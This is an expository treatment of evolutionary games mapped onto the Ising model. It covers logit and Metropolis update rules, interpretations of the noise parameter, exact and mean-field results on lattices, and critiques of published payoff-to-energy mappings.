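The proof uses only the ratio between the probabilities of a move and its reversal, so any rule that gives the ratio exp(Δ/K) and can reach every configuration has the same stationary distribution. The best-known alternative comes from a group led by Nicholas Metropolis at Los Alamos in the 1950s, who wanted to compute averages over the Boltzmann distribution without listing all the configurations. In a game, a randomly chosen player compares her other strategy with her present one. She always switches if the other strategy pays at least as much, and she switches with probability exp(−L/K) if it pays L less.

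Moving to the better strategy thus has probability 1, and moving back has probability exp(−L/K), which gives the required ratio. The long-run cooperator fraction is the same under both rules, but the time taken to reach it differs because a Metropolis player is between one and two times as likely to switch as a logit player in the same position. At K = 2, a defector who would lose 4 by cooperating switches with probability 0.135 under the Metropolis rule and 0.119 under the logit rule. When both strategies pay the same, a Metropolis player always switches and a logit player switches half the time.

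Several authors arrived at the logit rule by another route, under the name "self-questioning". In *Self-questioning games and ping-pong effect in the BA network* (Gao, Wang and Wang, 2007), each player compares her actual payoff M with the payoff M′ she would have had from the opposite strategy against the same neighbours. She then switches with probability 1/(1 + exp[(M − M′)/K]). A cooperator remains a cooperator with the same probability that a defector in the same position would become one, so a player's next strategy does not depend on her present one, and the rule is equivalent to the logit rule. Gao, Wang and Wang observe that her strategy therefore depends entirely on her neighbours, even though she considers only her own payoffs.

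In their simulations, however, all 10,000 players revised simultaneously. The game was the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player surrounded by defectors earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. When nearly everyone defected, about half of the players therefore switched to cooperation at the next step, and nearly all defected again at the step after that. On well-connected networks with low noise, the cooperator fraction jumped between 0 and 1/2. Its average of 0.25 results from the simultaneous revision and is not a thermal average.

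In a 2016 model by Yang, Li and colleagues, one randomly chosen player at a time questions her own strategy. They likened the procedure to the Metropolis algorithm and called the noise a "social temperature". *Evolutionary games with self-questioning adaptive mechanism and the Ising model* (2017) then set out the mapping for the Prisoner's Dilemma, snowdrift and stag hunt games, in which the payoffs combine into a coupling and a field. For players on a chain, the known solution of the Ising model gives an exact solution of the game. The paper uses this solution to test common approximations. The accuracy of one that treats players as independent depends on the payoffs, while one that tracks neighbouring pairs is exact on the chain.

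### What K might stand for

Szabó and Borsos list three meanings for K: fluctuations in the payoffs, errors in the players' decisions, and the risk a player accepts in the hope of finding something better in the long run. All three can produce the same formula, but they involve different assumptions about the player.

In the first reading, she always takes the better option, but the payoffs vary. Each time she decides, a random disturbance shifts her gain Δ, and she cooperates if the result is positive. If the disturbance follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, her probability of cooperating follows the logit rule exactly, and K is about 0.55 times the disturbance's standard deviation.

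If the disturbances are normally distributed, no single temperature describes the player exactly. The log-odds of cooperating are 1.67 when Δ is one standard deviation and 3.76 when it is two, whereas under the logit rule the second figure would be twice the first. Fitting K to each separately gives 0.60 and 0.53 standard deviations. One value may still be a fair approximation over a narrow range of payoffs.

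In the second reading, the payoffs are fixed and the player sometimes chooses the worse option because she miscalculates or gives the choice too little attention. Blume, in *Population Games*, considers such unmodelled limits on rationality the most important of the usual justifications for random choice. The logit rule adds the assumption that the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with the payoff lost.

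In the third, she randomises on purpose. Suppose that she values variety in her own behaviour and chooses her probability of cooperating, p, to maximise

pΔ − K[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The first term is her expected gain over always defecting. The second is K times the entropy of her choice, which is largest when p = 1/2. Their sum is largest when ln[p/(1 − p)] = Δ/K, which is the logit rule again. K is then the payoff she will give up for one more unit of entropy.

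*Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game* (2026) develops a related idea for players who look ahead. They face a penalty, also based on entropy, for controlling how they switch between states. In a steady equilibrium, their behaviour satisfies detailed balance, with an effective temperature that acts as the weight on this penalty. But a value function that takes the future into account replaces the energy, so this temperature does not apply to the Ising energy of the immediate payoffs.

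### Only the ratio of payoffs to noise counts

K enters the rule only through Δ/K. Doubling all four payoffs doubles J, h and every Δ, so it has the same effect on the players' behaviour as halving K. For example, players behave the same way with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 at K = 2 as they do with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 at K = 1.

Whether a population is hot or cold depends on the size of K relative to the coupling and the field. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 on the square lattice, K = 1 is four times the coupling strength but only a third of the field strength. The noise is strong enough to overwhelm most of the influence that neighbours have on one another, but too weak to overcome the general incentive to defect.

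Raising the stakes lowers the population's effective temperature only if K stays constant. This is plausible if K measures a fixed amount of inattention. If K instead measures fluctuations that grow in proportion to the payoffs, doubling the payoffs also doubles K, and behaviour does not change. The mathematics is consistent with both cases, so experiments with human players are needed to decide between them.

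### A temperature without heat

The lecture notes *Thermodynamical behaviour in evolutionary games* state that the logit rule in a potential game ensures that the laws of thermodynamics hold. Szabó and Borsos more cautiously limit the analogy to "thermostatics", the theory of systems already in equilibrium, and call the first and second laws meaningless in this setting.

Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy is conserved, but when a player switches strategy, the potential of the lattice rises or falls with no compensating change elsewhere. In a real magnet, the energy would pass to or from a heat bath at temperature K. Players have no heat bath, and the modeller sets K in their decision rule. Two bodies in thermal contact reach a common temperature, but the theory gives no reason why two populations with different values of K should reach a common value when they meet.

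Physicists also have to assume the noise in the Ising model. Szabó and Borsos point out that, according to quantum mechanics, each configuration of the model would stay as it is forever. Glauber's rule represents the assumed contact with a heat bath.

Every result that follows from the Boltzmann distribution alone carries over to the game, including the relation between the population's response to a small change in the field and its spontaneous fluctuations. If a small bonus for cooperators raises the field slightly, the magnetisation rises by N/K times its variance for each unit of field. An observer who knew K could therefore predict the effect of a small bonus by measuring how much cooperation fluctuates without one.

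### Errors with a constant probability

Economists often use a simpler kind of noise. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published models in which a player chooses her best response with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε, regardless of how much the mistake lowers her payoff. With ε = 0.05, a player in the running example cooperates 5 per cent of the time, both among defectors, where cooperating lowers her payoff by 4, and among cooperators, where it lowers her payoff by 8.

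In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is always the best response, so a fraction ε of the players cooperate in the long run, independently of one another. The players are formally equivalent to uncoupled spins in a field, but the payoffs do not affect that field. Doubling the payoffs, or changing the coupling by making fear larger than greed, does not change the players' behaviour, so the model has no temperature that converts payoffs into probabilities.

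In a stag hunt, the difference goes deeper. On a square lattice, detailed balance requires each additional cooperating neighbour to change the logarithm of the odds of cooperating by the same amount. (Otherwise the four-move loop fails for some pair of neighbours.) Under the logit rule this amount is 4J/K. Take the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, in which a player gains by cooperating if at least three of her four neighbours do:

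| Cooperating neighbours | Gain from cooperating | Log-odds, logit rule with K = 2 | Log-odds, constant errors with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −4.0 | −2.94 |
| 1 | −5 | −2.5 | −2.94 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.0 | −2.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.94 |

The logit column rises in equal steps of 1.5. The last column has a single jump, and no choice of J, h and K can reproduce it.

The two kinds of noise can still favor the same equilibrium as errors become very rare. In *How Noise Matters*, Blume compares them in large populations where everyone plays everyone else. If the game has two equilibria and one is risk-dominant, both lead the population to spend almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes. The same holds for any rule in which the log-odds depend only on the payoff gain and change sign with it. For rules without that symmetry, Blume constructs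 games in which vanishing noise selects the other equilibrium.

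## How temperature changes cooperation when players compare their own two options

Players of the donation game choose independently, since their coupling is zero. Each always loses zc by cooperating, so under the logit rule the fraction of cooperators is

1/(1 + exp(zc/K))

With four neighbours and c = 1, 1.8 per cent of players cooperate at K = 1, 26.9 per cent at K = 4 and 40.1 per cent at K = 10. The fraction approaches one half as K grows. Extra neighbours reduce cooperation because each one adds c to the loss from cooperating. On a chain, where players have two neighbours, 11.9 per cent cooperate at K = 1.

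Every cooperator here has chosen the option with the lower payoff, as in any strict Prisoner's Dilemma. But when J is not zero, one player's cooperation changes how much her neighbours would lose by cooperating too.

### An exact solution on the chain

On a chain with its ends joined, the Boltzmann weight of a configuration is a product of one factor per link. Let F = P − S be fear and G = T − R be greed, as before, and set the potential of a link between two defectors to zero. It is then −F for a link between a cooperator and a defector, and −(F + G) for a link between two cooperators. The factors form a two-by-two table called the transfer matrix:

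| | Next player cooperates | Next player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | exp(−(F + G)/K) | exp(−F/K) |
| **Player defects** | exp(−F/K) | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by itself sums the weights over both choices of the player in between, so multiplying N copies around the ring covers all 2^N configurations. On a long chain, only the largest eigenvalue matters. If its eigenvector has entries x for cooperation and y for defection, the fraction of cooperators is x²/(x² + y²). The entries are squared because the rest of the chain contributes one factor on each side of a player.

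With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, F is 1 and G is 2. At K = 1 the matrix entries are 0.050, 0.368, 0.368 and 1, the largest eigenvalue is 1.126, and x/y is 0.342. The fraction of cooperators is 0.117/1.117, or 10.5 per cent. The probability that a cooperator's right-hand neighbour also cooperates is the first entry divided by the eigenvalue, or 4.4 per cent. Cooperators on this chain tend to be isolated, as the negative coupling implies.

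In Ising terms the same calculation gives

m = sinh(h/K)/√(sinh²(h/K) + exp(−4J/K))

With J = −1/4 and h = −3/2, m is −0.791 at K = 1, which is again 10.5 per cent. Sarkar and Benjamin apply this formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the field of a single link. When they lower P to 0.5, they find that about 35 per cent of players cooperate whatever the noise. With the field of both links, the figure is 19.8 per cent at K = 1 and falls to zero as the noise vanishes. (A rival formula for the chain, based on total payoffs, comes up in the next section.)

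The table compares three games on the chain with the same field, h = −3/2, and different couplings.

| K | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 (J = −1/4) | Donation game, c = 1.5 (J = 0) | Payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1 (J = +1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 18.2% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 32.1% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 42.9% | 42.6% | 42.2% |

At high noise the three columns are nearly equal, because the fraction of cooperators is close to 1/2 − |h|/(2K) and the coupling hardly matters. At low noise they differ by a factor of about fifty. Cooperators are then so rare that each one has only defecting neighbours and loses 2F by cooperating. The fraction is close to exp(−2F/K), so it depends almost entirely on fear. Greed matters only when cooperators are common enough to be neighbours.

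In every strict Prisoner's Dilemma on the chain, cooperation rises steadily with noise. Writing J and h in terms of fear and greed turns the formula for m into

m = −A/√(A² + 4), with A = exp(F/K) − exp(−G/K)

As K grows, the first exponential falls towards 1 and the second rises towards 1, so A falls from infinity to zero. The magnetisation therefore rises from −1 to 0, and the fraction of cooperators from zero to one half, without ever falling. This requires F and G to be positive, which they are in every strict Prisoner's Dilemma. For J of zero or above, inequalities that Robert Griffiths proved in 1967 show that both quantities also rise steadily on every lattice.

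### Why cooperators never become a majority

The limit of one half holds on any lattice where all players have the same number of neighbours, at every K and for either sign of J. The proof uses the free energy per player,

f(h) = −(K/N) ln Σ exp(−H/K)

where the sum runs over all configurations. Differentiating once with respect to h gives −m. Differentiating again gives minus the variance of Σσ, divided by NK. A variance cannot be negative, so f is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as h increases.

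Exchanging cooperation and defection for every player at once leaves the coupling term unchanged, because agreeing neighbours still agree, but changes the sign of the field term. The sum covers all configurations, so f(h) = f(−h). A smooth function with this symmetry has zero slope at h = 0. Since f is also concave, its slope is positive for negative h, so m is negative there. In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma h is always negative, so defectors outnumber cooperators on average in the long run.

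The proof uses only the sign of h, so it also applies to any stag hunt or snowdrift game in which T + P exceeds R + S. But it assumes the Boltzmann distribution, which players who copy their neighbours do not follow. Their cooperation can peak at an intermediate noise level.

### The mean-field approximation

No exact formula is known for the square lattice in a field, and a Prisoner's Dilemma always has one. The usual first approximation is mean-field theory, which replaces each neighbour's choice with the population average. Every player then experiences a total field of h + zJm, and the magnetisation has to satisfy

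m = tanh[(h + zJm)/K]

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 this becomes m = tanh[−(3 + m)/K]. Solving it gives 1.7 per cent cooperators at K = 1 and 22.7 per cent at K = 4. A direct expansion for rare cooperators agrees with the value at K = 1. The approximation works well here because the neighbours together contribute at most 1 to a total field of about 3, so errors in their contribution have little effect.

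The mean-field approximation is much less accurate when the coupling dominates. With positive J and no field, its equation has only the solution m = 0 at high noise, but below K = zJ two more appear, one with mostly cooperators and one with mostly defectors. This predicts a transition at K = 2J on the chain, which has no transition at any positive K. On the square lattice, it predicts a transition at 4J. Onsager's exact value is 2J/ln(1 + √2), which *Field-driven transition in an Ising magnet with mixed interactions* (de Queiroz, 2009) gives as 2.2691853 for J = 1. An approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours comes closer, with 2.885J.

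In a weak field, the mean-field equation still has three solutions at low noise, and the population stays near whichever solution it started closest to. Szabó and Borsos suggest that this could describe a different society, in which each player picks z partners at random from the whole population. On a lattice, a chance cluster of the favoured strategy can grow at its edges until it takes over. With random partners, no such clusters form, so a population can remain in the less favoured state.

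### No phase transition in the Prisoner's Dilemma on the square lattice

A phase transition like the Ising model's would mean that a very large lattice has more than one equilibrium state, so choices held fixed along a distant border would still affect the players in the middle.

For positive J, the field rules this out. Georgii, Häggström and Maes, in *The random geometry of equilibrium phases*, explain that the field acts on every site of a region, while the influence of the border grows more slowly than the region itself. In a large enough region the field decides, and any nonzero field leaves a single equilibrium state at every temperature. (An infinite tree is an exception for some fields, because its border is about as large as its interior.)

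For negative J, a weak field does not destroy the chequerboard. On a plot of field against noise, a critical line encloses the chequerboard phase, running from K = 2.269|J| at zero field to |h| = 4|J| at zero noise. A strict Prisoner's Dilemma has |h| above 4|J|, so it lies outside this phase at zero noise. But if the line bulged towards stronger fields at higher noise, the players could still form a chequerboard at some intermediate K. Physicists call this re-entrance, and it occurs for the antiferromagnet on the triangular lattice. *Critical line of honeycomb-lattice anisotropic Ising antiferromagnets in a field* (2012) notes that the simpler ground states of the square lattice do not by themselves exclude it. An approximate method had predicted it for a square lattice with positive couplings in one direction and negative ones in the other.

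Near zero noise, the hard-square gas gives the direction of the line. When |h| is close to 4|J| and K is small, neighbouring cooperators are almost impossible, and each isolated cooperator has a weight, or activity, of exp(2(4|J| − |h|)/K) relative to a defector. Baxter, in *Planar lattice gases with nearest-neighbour exclusion*, gives 3.7962 as the activity at which hard squares order into a chequerboard. Setting the two equal gives

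|h| ≈ 4|J| − 0.667K

The line therefore bends inwards from its end point. *Critical line of the triangular Ising antiferromagnet in a field* (2023) applies the same argument to the triangular lattice, using the critical activity of hard hexagons, (11 + 5√5)/2. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the activity is exp(−4F/K), which is always below 1.

Georgii and colleagues present a theorem that also covers all higher noise levels. It compares two copies of a large lattice with different choices fixed along their borders. The random choices in the copies can be matched up so that a player in the middle differs between them only if an unbroken path of differing players connects her to the border. Each player on the path differs with probability at most p, the largest change in her probability of cooperating that her neighbours' choices can cause. If p is below the lattice's site percolation threshold, which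 is about 0.593 on the square lattice, the probability of such a path falls to zero as the lattice grows, so the equilibrium state is unique.

In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates with a probability below 1/2 whatever her neighbours do, so p is below 1/2. For example, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 at K = 1, the probability ranges from 0.03 to 1.8 per cent, and p is less than 0.02. The condition holds for either sign of J and at any K above zero, so the critical line cannot extend beyond |h| = 4|J|. The population therefore has no transition between order and disorder at any noise level. On the cubic lattice, the percolation threshold is only about 0.31, so the same proof covers only part of the range.

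### A stag hunt and a snowdrift game with the same critical noise

When R = 1 and P = 0, a stag hunt with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5 has J = 1/4, and a snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5 has J = −1/4. Neither game has a field. On the square lattice, Onsager's result gives both the same critical noise, K = 2.269 × 0.25, or about 0.57.

Below it, the stag hunters settle into one of two states, with mostly cooperators or mostly defectors. The snowdrift players form one of the two chequerboards, with cooperators mostly on one colour of square. Relabelling cooperation and defection on every second square turns one game into the other, so a single formula gives the strength of the order in both:

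m = [1 − 1/sinh⁴(2|J|/K)]^(1/8)

For the stag hunt, m is the magnetisation in the cooperative state. For the snowdrift game, m is the magnetisation on the colour where most players cooperate.

| K | Stag hunt: cooperators in the cooperative state | Snowdrift: cooperators on the two colours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 99.0% | 99.0% and 1.0% |
| 0.50 | 95.6% | 95.6% and 4.4% |
| 0.55 | 89.2% | 89.2% and 10.8% |
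| 0.56 | 85.4% | 85.4% and 14.6% |
| 0.58 | 50% | 50% and 50% |

The order is still strong just below the critical noise and then collapses. In the snowdrift game, half the players overall cooperate at every noise level, so noise changes which players cooperate but not how many.

Szabó and Borsos simulated this snowdrift game and found excellent agreement with Onsager's formula. They had no data for m below 0.5, because fluctuations near the critical noise become very large and slow. They also simulated games with small fields. In stag hunts with T = 0.5 and S = −0.49 or −0.499, the field slightly favours cooperation, and the sudden drop becomes a smooth decline. In a snowdrift game with T = 1.4 and S = 0.3, the field affects both chequerboards equally, so the transition remains, but it occurs at a lower noise than the coupling alone would give.

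At the critical noise, the stag hunt is extremely sensitive to a bonus for either strategy, because m is proportional to |h|^(1/15) for small fields. Making the bonus a thousand times smaller reduces its effect on m by only 37 per cent.

The match between the two games requires a lattice whose sites can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. The triangular lattice fails this condition because it contains groups of three mutual neighbours. Amaral, Perc and colleagues (2017), in *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration*, simulated the snowdrift game on this lattice under the logit rule at K = 0.1. About 35 per cent of players cooperated when S was below T − 1, and about 65 per cent when it was above. In the corresponding ideal patterns, one third and two thirds of players cooperate, and each player of the minority strategy is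 surrounded by six of the majority. The field is zero on the line S = T − 1, so cooperators are in the minority exactly where the field is negative, as the free-energy proof requires.

Amaral and colleagues nevertheless argue that the snowdrift game and the antiferromagnet are not formally identical, because setting the four payoffs equal to the four energies of a spin and its neighbour gives contradictory conditions on J and the field. The payoffs therefore cannot be Ising energies. But the logit rule uses only the difference between a player's two payoffs, and these differences do match the Ising energy differences, so their simulations are simulations of an Ising antiferromagnet.

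### Cooperation that lasts although the field opposes it

The long-run distribution can poorly predict how players behave in a stag hunt over any realistic period. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) points out that, at low noise, players in a game with several equilibria of similar potential tend to stay in one of them for a long time, although the long-run distribution gives each about the same weight. With a weak field, the population may even be stuck in a state that has almost no long-run weight.

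Take again the stag hunt with T = 0.5 and S = −0.6, where J = 0.275 and h = −0.1. In the long run, defectors are the majority at every noise level. Now suppose that everyone starts by cooperating. A square block of defectors with side L has 4L links to cooperators around its edge, each of which lowers the potential by 2J. Each defector inside raises the potential by 2|h|. The potential therefore changes by

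2|h|L² − 8JL

The potential falls until L = 2J/|h|, or 5.5 players, and rises after that. Smaller blocks tend to shrink and larger ones to grow. At the turning point the potential is about 6 below its starting value, so the weight of such a block relative to full cooperation is about exp(−6/K). That is 2 × 10⁻⁹ at K = 0.3 and 10⁻¹³ at K = 0.2. The estimate is rough because real blocks are not perfect squares, but it shows how quickly the waiting time grows as noise falls.

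Once a large enough block exists, it spreads along its edges. A player at a corner of the boundary has two neighbours of each kind, so their effects cancel and only the field biases her choice. Szabó and Borsos calculate the average speed at which a step moves along the boundary under the logit rule, which in Ising terms is tanh(h/K). At K = 0.2 the speed is −0.46, and the minus sign means that cooperators lose ground.

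In a stag hunt with no field and noise below the critical level, players who start with random choices form patches of both strategies. The typical width of these patches grows as the square root of time. Without noise, the patches can stop growing. Szabó and Borsos cite simulations in which about a third of runs froze into straight stripes, often just two, because no player along a straight boundary could gain by switching.

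### The weak Prisoner's Dilemma as noise vanishes

As the noise K approaches zero, cooperation disappears in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma but persists in the weak version, where T = b, because a player whose neighbours all defect is indifferent between her two options and cooperates with probability one half. If at least one neighbour cooperates, she gains at least b − 1 by defecting, so at low noise she almost always defects.

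On the chain, fear is zero, so A = 1 − exp(−(b − 1)/K). As K falls to zero, A approaches 1 instead of infinity, and m approaches −1/√5. The fraction of cooperators therefore approaches (1 − 1/√5)/2, or 27.6 per cent, for any b above 1. This fraction rises with noise. With b = 1.5, it is 34.9 per cent at K = 0.5 and 40.3 per cent at K = 1.

The limiting state gives equal probability to every configuration without neighbouring cooperators. On the square lattice this is the hard-square gas at activity one. It has no exact solution, but Baxter calculated its density numerically to about forty decimal places. The density is 0.22657, so 22.7 per cent of players cooperate. An activity of one is far below the critical value of 3.7962, so the cooperators do not form a chequerboard.

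Amaral and colleagues found this remaining cooperation in simulations of the weak game at K = 0.1, on square and triangular lattices of 10,000 players. A minimum level of cooperation survived however high the temptation. They explained it with a refined mean-field equation, which treats neighbours as independent but averages over the number of them who cooperate. As K approaches zero, only the case of no cooperating neighbours contributes, and for a cooperator fraction ρ the equation reduces to

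ρ = (1 − ρ)^z/2

This says that a player cooperates half the time if all z neighbours defect, and otherwise never. Its solutions are close to the exact values, which for the honeycomb and triangular lattices also come from Baxter:

| Lattice | Neighbours | Cooperators as K approaches 0 | Refined mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Honeycomb | 3 | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Square | 4 | 22.7% | 20.2% |
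| Triangular | 6 | 16.2% | 16.7% |

The simpler mean-field equation, m = tanh[(h + zJm)/K], wrongly predicts that cooperation vanishes in this limit because it gives every player the same average neighbourhood. The actual cooperators are the players with no cooperating neighbours. If we let the two colours of the square lattice have different averages, the equation also predicts a chequerboard below about K = 0.68(b − 1), which the percolation argument rules out.

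A very small amount of fear completely changes the low-noise limit but has little effect at higher noise. On the chain with T = 1.5, R = 1 and P = 0, lowering S from 0 (the weak game) to −0.01 reduces the share of cooperators at K = 0.1 from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent. With S = −0.01, that share falls to 9.7 per cent at K = 0.01 and about two in a billion at K = 0.001.

The same effect helps explain why Amaral and colleagues saw cooperation survive in strict Prisoner's Dilemmas for a range of S around −0.15. At their noise level, K = 0.1, the activity of a lone cooperator on the square lattice is exp(4S/K). At high temptation, this gives about 8 per cent cooperators for S = −0.05 and about a quarter of 1 per cent for S = −0.15. The range comes from the noise and shrinks in proportion to K, so at K = 0.01 the same fractions would occur at S = −0.005 and S = −0.015.

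## Why the energy is not the total payoff, and a dispute over the one-dimensional chain

In the donation game, a player who switches from defection to cooperation loses c on each of her z links, while each of her neighbours gains b. The total payoff therefore rises by z(b − c), but the potential falls by zc because it tracks only the switching player's own change in payoff.

With b = 3 and c = 1 on a square lattice, each additional cooperator raises the total payoff by 8 and lowers the potential by 4. On a 10 × 10 lattice, universal cooperation has a total payoff of 800 and a potential of −400, while both are zero under universal defection. Universal defection is therefore the Ising ground state, even though it has the lowest total payoff of all 2^100 configurations.

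The total payoff also has an Ising form, but with different parameters. Adding up what both players earn on every link gives a coupling of 2J and a field of z(R − P)/2. This field is positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas h is negative. For payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 on the square lattice, the field is +4 and h is −3.

Selfish players do not follow this second energy, but players who cared enough about one another would. Suppose each player multiplies her neighbours' payoffs by a factor *a* and adds them to her own when she compares her options. In the donation game her field becomes z(ab − c)/2, which favours cooperation when *a* exceeds c/b, which is one third in the example. At a = 1, the potential and the total payoff coincide.

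### The ranking that two spins lose

Galam and Walliser sorted two-player games by the players' best responses. Counting ties, each player has nine possible patterns, which makes 81 combinations, or 15 if relabelled versions of the same game count once. Two spins can reproduce all 15, provided that each spin may have its own coupling to the other. Matching pennies, for instance, needs a coupling of +1 for one player and −1 for the other. (Two such spins have no common energy, just as the game has no potential.)

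The mapping to Ising form subtracts from each payoff the average of the two payoffs a player could get against the same choice by her opponent. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this average is 4 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector.

| Outcome for the player | Payoff | Ising payoff | Ising payoff plus extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Only she cooperates | 0 | −0.5 | −2.25 |
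| Only she defects | 5 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0.5 | −1.25 |

The Ising payoffs preserve greed and fear, but they give mutual defection a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. This happens in every symmetric game whose only equilibrium is mutual defection. If h₁ is the field from one link, the Ising payoff is J − h₁ for mutual defection and J + h₁ for mutual cooperation. The first must be positive for mutual defection to be an equilibrium, and the second must be negative for mutual cooperation not to be one.

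Adding Galam and Walliser's extra term, kσ′, restores the ranking. σ′ is the other player's spin, and k is the coefficient of the other player's choice in the payoffs, which is 1.75 in this example. The result is the last column of the table, which differs from the original payoffs only by their average, 2.25. Galam and Walliser's own example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 0, has no coupling, a field of −1, k = 2 and a constant of 3.

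The extra term cannot affect a selfish player's choice, because it cancels when she compares her two options. The name "altruistic" is therefore misleading, since a player whose payoff includes the term merely benefits from other people's cooperation.

Once the term kσ′ is put into a shared energy, it acts as a field on the neighbour, who then behaves as if she cared about the first player's payoff. Galam and Walliser tried a shared energy of this kind by adding the two players' energies, which gives the total payoff with its sign reversed. The sum identifies the Pareto optimum of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it gives the individual players the wrong incentives.

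### A chain with payoffs as energies

Adami and Hintze (2017), in *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, used summed payoffs as the energy. They placed players of the donation game on a ring and added up what each earned against the next player round. With n cooperators the sum is n(b − c), since each cooperator pays c once and provides b once. They then gave each configuration a weight of exp(−sum/K). Every cooperator multiplies this weight by exp(−(b − c)/K) wherever she stands on the ring, so the players are independent and

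m = −tanh((b − c)/(2K))

The minus sign, which means that most players defect, comes from a mistake, though Adami and Hintze present mostly defecting as the well-known result for a Prisoner's Dilemma. They explain that payoffs can be turned into energies by subtracting each payoff from the largest one, but they skip this step because it only adds a constant. The step also reverses the sign. Without the reversal, the configurations with the highest payoffs have the highest energies, so the Boltzmann distribution favours those in which the players earn least, which in the donation game means defection.

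With the sign reversed, m = +tanh((b − c)/(2K)) and most players cooperate, as expected if the distribution favours a high total payoff. Neither version describes players who choose by comparing their own two options. At K = 1 and c = 1, raising b from 3 to 5 lowers the share of cooperators from 11.9 to 1.8 per cent in the published formula, whereas b has no effect under the logit rule.

### The public goods game and the single-player remedy

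The difference between the total payoff and a player's own payoff came to light in the same paper. In Adami and Hintze's public goods game, each player on the ring forms a group with her two neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1, and the group multiplies all contributions by r and divides the result equally among its three members. This time the authors did reverse the sign. Using the summed payoffs of the whole ring, they obtained

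m = tanh((r − 1)/(2K))

so cooperators become the majority at r = 1, although earlier work and their own simulations put the change at r = 3.

Both thresholds follow from the payoffs. A player who contributes 1 gets back r/3, so she gains only if r is above 3. Each of her two neighbours also receives r/3, so the total payoff rises if r is above 1. Adami and Hintze themselves attributed the discrepancy to their first calculation maximising the payoff of the whole population, while evolution favours individuals. They add that one would expect a threshold of 1 if selection acted on groups.

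Their remedy was to drop the sum and keep only the payoff of one focal player with her two neighbours. The result is

m = tanh((r/3 − 1)/(2K))

which changes sign at r = 3. They checked it with simulations of 1,024 players, averaging 100 runs of two million updates for each value of r, and found close agreement. The main text describes players adopting a competitor's strategy. According to the methods section, however, a randomly chosen player compares her payoff with what the other strategy would earn in her place, which is the logit rule. (As printed, the formula makes her more likely to switch to the worse strategy. The simulated players cooperate above r = 3, so this is presumably a misprint.)

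Adami and Hintze describe the change at r = 3 as a phase transition, and say it can occur in one dimension because the three-player interaction is not short-range. But players on the ring interact only with those at most two places away, and m passes smoothly through zero at any positive K. The majority changes without a phase transition, which is consistent with the theorem that rules out phase transitions in chains with short-range interactions.

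The remedy gives the right answer here because contributing changes a player's payoff by r/3 − 1 whatever her neighbours do. It can fail in other games because it uses the focal player's payoff to weight her neighbours' choices as well as her own. Benjamin and Tah (2024) write out the version for a player with one neighbour in *Game susceptibility, Correlation and Payoff capacity as a measure of Cooperative behaviour*. In that version, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and K = 1, the focal player cooperates 12.2 per cent of the time and her neighbour 97.8 per cent. The two players are identical and in the same position, so these figures should be equal.

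### Sarkar and Benjamin's objections

Sarkar and Benjamin tested Adami and Hintze's formula for the Prisoner's Dilemma at its two extremes. When b − c is close to b, the cost of cooperating, c, is close to zero, so players should be nearly indifferent and m should be close to zero, but the formula gives a large majority of defectors. When b − c is close to zero, c is nearly b and defection is clearly better, but the formula gives equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

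Both objections are correct. The formula depends on b − c, the amount a cooperator adds to the total payoff, but a player's choice depends on c. Sarkar and Benjamin's own formula for this game, m = −tanh(c/(2K)), correctly depends on c. The table gives the percentage of cooperators at K = 1 with b = 3.

| Cost c | Adami and Hintze | Same formula, sign reversed | Sarkar and Benjamin | Logit rule with two neighbours |
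|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 47.5% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| 2.9 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5.2% | 0.3% |

The match between the first and last columns at c = 1 is a coincidence, which occurs whenever b is three times c.

In *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit*, Benjamin and Sarkar (2019) extended the criticism to a two-player public goods game. Two providers earn 2g each, and two free riders earn nothing. If only one player provides, she earns g − c/2 and the free rider earns g + c/2. Providing is therefore the better choice when g is above c/2. For this game, Adami and Hintze's first method gives m = −tanh(g/K), which does not depend on the cost c and predicts a majority of free riders for any positive g.

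In an appendix, Benjamin and Sarkar point out that physical systems minimise energy while players maximise payoffs. They also show that, as the noise vanishes, the average payoff under this method goes to zero even when both players should provide and earn 2g. Correcting the sign alone would not fix the method, because the average payoff would then approach 2g in every case, which is right for g above c/2 but wrong below it. Both papers reject the method, which predicts universal free riding in the 2019 paper and universal provision in Benjamin and Tah's, where the sign is corrected.

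### A field of half the right size

Sarkar and Benjamin's alternative, which they later called "Nash equilibrium mapping", applies Galam and Walliser's transformation to two players and puts the resulting J and h into the exact formula for an infinite chain. Benjamin and Dash (2019) state in *Thermodynamic susceptibility as a measure of cooperative behavior in social dilemmas* that the procedure maps only the Nash equilibrium and cannot represent the Pareto optimum. This description also fits any other mapping based on the potential.

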